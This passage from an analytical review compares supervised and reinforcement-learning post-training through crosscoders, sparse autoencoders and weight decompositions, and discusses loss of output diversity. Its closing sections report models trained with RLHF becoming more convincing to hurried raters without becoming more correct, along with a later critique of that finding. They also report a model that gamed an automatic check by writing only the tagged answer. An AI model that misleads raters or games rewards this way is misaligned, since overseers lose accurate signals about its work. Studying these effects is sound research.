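is near 0.5 if both models use the feature, near 1 if only the new model does, and near 0 if only the starting model does. Most features scored about 0.5 in both comparisons. Supervised training produced many features above 0.8 and also left some near 0, which the new model had apparently abandoned. Reinforcement learning produced few of either kind. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also trained both ways, showed the same contrast.

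The researchers attribute the difference to the training signal, because a reward for the final answer doesn't force a model to copy another model's style. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 50 times higher in supervised training, so some of the extra change may come from larger adjustments.

They also identified features that might explain why learning maths helped with other subjects. For each of five tests, they collected the questions that the starting model got wrong and the model trained with reinforcement learning got right, then looked for features that were stronger in the trained model. They found 50 such features shared across all five tests in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Turning these features off in the trained models made 14% to 46% of the correct answers wrong. Strengthening them in the starting models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the wrong ones.

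The choice of questions makes these effects look stronger than they are. The model answered every question wrongly before training and correctly afterward, so edits could only improve the original model's answers and worsen the trained model's. On a question with four options, changing a wrong answer to one of the other three at random gives the correct answer a third of the time, and several of the improvements were close to that, at 33% to 38%. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with random features, which would have shown how much any edit of the same size can change the answers.

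### Following the same features through training

Shi and colleagues also tracked the 50 features most specific to the trained model at each checkpoint. After supervised training, many stayed the same from one checkpoint to the next, but after reinforcement learning almost none did. They conclude that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising a model's features. However, they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and separate crosscoders can learn different features from similar activations. When few features stand out, small differences can easily change which ones rank in the top 50.

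Du and colleagues avoided this problem by training a single sparse autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all the later checkpoints, so each feature corresponds to the same direction throughout training. Their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received a reward only if its answer was correct and appeared in a required format, such as inside a particular tag.

Most of the change occurred in about ten features. The largest change in layer 27, near the output, was more than four times the largest change in layer 6. The features that became stronger responded mainly to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. Those that became weaker responded to connecting words and to the things and units in the problem.

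To test whether the stronger features caused the improvement, the researchers added them to the starting model's activations:

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

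Adding the features reproduced the effect of training, but training mostly changed the format of the answers. The differences in the middle column are small compared with their margins of error. Du and colleagues claim that these features recover about 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. That improvement is therefore mainly in how the model presents answers rather than in its ability to find them.

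In another experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned to solve 29 school maths problems that it had got wrong when always choosing the most likely next token. Before training, 23.5% of its random samples for these problems were correct, and it solved each problem at least once in 64 samples, so reweighting could account for all of these improvements. On school maths, putting worked examples in the prompt was nearly as effective as training, with 74.8% accuracy compared with 76.0%. On harder problems, accuracy was only 45.2% with worked examples, compared with 61.4% after training.

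Longer training may change more than the format of the model's answers. After another 2,000 steps, the main model's accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The trained model also needed a particular set of features for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on school maths from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point. Adding the arithmetic features to the starting model recovered only 6 points of a 34-point improvement. These features stayed active throughout the trained model's answer but faded in the starting model. Reinforcement learning may therefore have trained the model to sustain a computation it could already begin.

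None of this rules out new features. The autoencoder failed to reproduce slightly more than half of the variance in the activations, so it could have missed them. The abstract mentions a synthetic test for new features, but the paper doesn't report the results.

### Why the weights look so similar

He and Cao found much less difference between kinds of post-training. They split each weight matrix into three parts:

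W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are input directions and the columns of U are output directions. Each singular value in Σ measures how strongly an input direction is linked to its output direction.

Their main comparison was between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and two models derived from it, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to imitate long written reasoning. Both kinds of training were supervised. In both models, nearly all the singular values had changed by about the same factor α, and the input and output directions had undergone nearly the same rotation Q:

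W′ ≈ α(UQ)Σ(VQ)ᵀ

When He and Cao replaced the instruction model's singular values with a scaled version of the original ones, its accuracy on school maths stayed at about 85%. When they undid the rotation on only one side in the attention matrices, accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that different kinds of post-training have essentially equivalent effects on the parameters.

But almost any small change can produce this pattern when a matrix has singular values that are close together. For example, if a 2-by-2 matrix has 1.01 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing the top right zero to 0.05 changes the singular values by only about 2% but rotates the input directions by about 40° and the output directions by about 39°. Undoing only one of these rotations would badly damage the matrix. The matching rotations may therefore show only that post-training changes the weights little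 compared with their size. A clearer difference was that the matrix that produces attention's output grew more than the others in the reasoning models.

For reinforcement learning, He and Cao analysed public models from several groups rather than controlled runs. These models fitted the pattern even more closely, as expected if reinforcement learning changes the weights less. Another public model, Gemma-2-2B-it, did learn from human feedback, but only after supervised training, and its developers averaged the models from the two stages. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of feedback.

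Similar weight changes can produce different features. Suppose a neuron responds only when its input exceeds 1, and a certain kind of text produces an input of 0.98. Increasing the neuron's weights by 5% raises that input to 1.03, so the neuron starts to respond to the text. A slight scaling of the weights may therefore appear as a new feature when the model's features are compared before and after the change. Large weight changes can also cancel out, as when one layer rotates its output and the next reverses the rotation. He and Cao's formula describes the form of a change, but its content depends on the particular rotation, which differs between models.

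### How answers lose variety

Preference training can make a model's answers less varied than its raters' preferences. Suppose 73% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. If β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1, the ideal model gives A 73% of the time, matching the raters. If β is 0.2, it gives A 99.3% of the time, and B almost disappears even though more than a quarter of raters preferred it.

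Tomihari describes another mechanism, which applies to any kind of reward. A token's score before softmax is the dot product of its row in the unembedding matrix and the last activation. When the model receives a positive reward for writing a token, training moves the token's row towards the current activation, φ. This changes the token's score in another context, with activation φ′, in proportion to φ · φ′. Tomihari proves that if these dot products are never negative, this part of the update favours the rewarded token over every other token in all contexts.

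Activations tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. The model more often generates tokens to which it already assigns high probability, so rewarding them tends to make its predictions more confident. The proof covers only the effect of changing the unembedding matrix, and changes in the other layers can be more selective.

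In 2024 Robert Kirk and colleagues found that human feedback helped models generalise to new kinds of input but substantially reduced the diversity of their outputs. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), by Sonia Murthy and colleagues, reported that alignment also reduces conceptual diversity. This matters if researchers use a model in place of a group of human participants, who often understand the same concept in different ways.

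A model that gives less varied answers may still have the concepts behind the answers it now rarely gives. In the example with β = 0.2, answer B still has a probability of 0.7%, and a different prompt could make it likely again.

### Better grounded or better liked?

The formula for preference training depends on what raters prefer and has no separate term for truth. If raters prefer a false answer 88% of the time, its probability can rise from 10% to 45%, just as a true answer's would if they preferred it as often. Feedback therefore improves accuracy only to the extent that raters can recognise accurate answers. This dependence on raters also weakens the argument that such training lets a model's words refer to the world.

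In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how well people with little time judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters had about 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer to a reading question or programming problem was correct. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. On reading questions, the raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% when the model had learned from a reward specific to that task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general reward. On programming problems, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

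These figures are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the original code had major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and encouraged models to exploit flaws in the reward. After fixing the problems in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often models learn to mislead people, but the argument from the formula is unaffected.

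Automatic checks have a similar weakness. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, the check rewarded a correct number in the right place, whether or not the model showed any reasoning. The model learned to write only the tagged answer to training problems, so its average answer to them shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. It still wrote solutions of normal length for other problems.

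None of the studies of activations and weights tests whether human feedback improves grounding. Shi and colleagues and Du and colleagues used no human raters, and Li and colleagues measured the spread of activations, not their connection to facts. Conklin and colleagues found a correlation between preference information and benchmark scores, but it doesn't separate what people like from what is correct.

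A crosscoder could help to show whether human feedback rewards true answers or merely persuasive ones. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions, one on hurried raters' choices and the other on carefully checked answers, and then use the crosscoder to compare both copies with the starting model. If the raters' choices improved grounding, features that track whether an answer is true should become stronger in both copies and affect their answers to new questions. If the raters mainly rewarded persuasive writing, the copy trained on their choices should rely more on features for confident wording, even when the answer is false.
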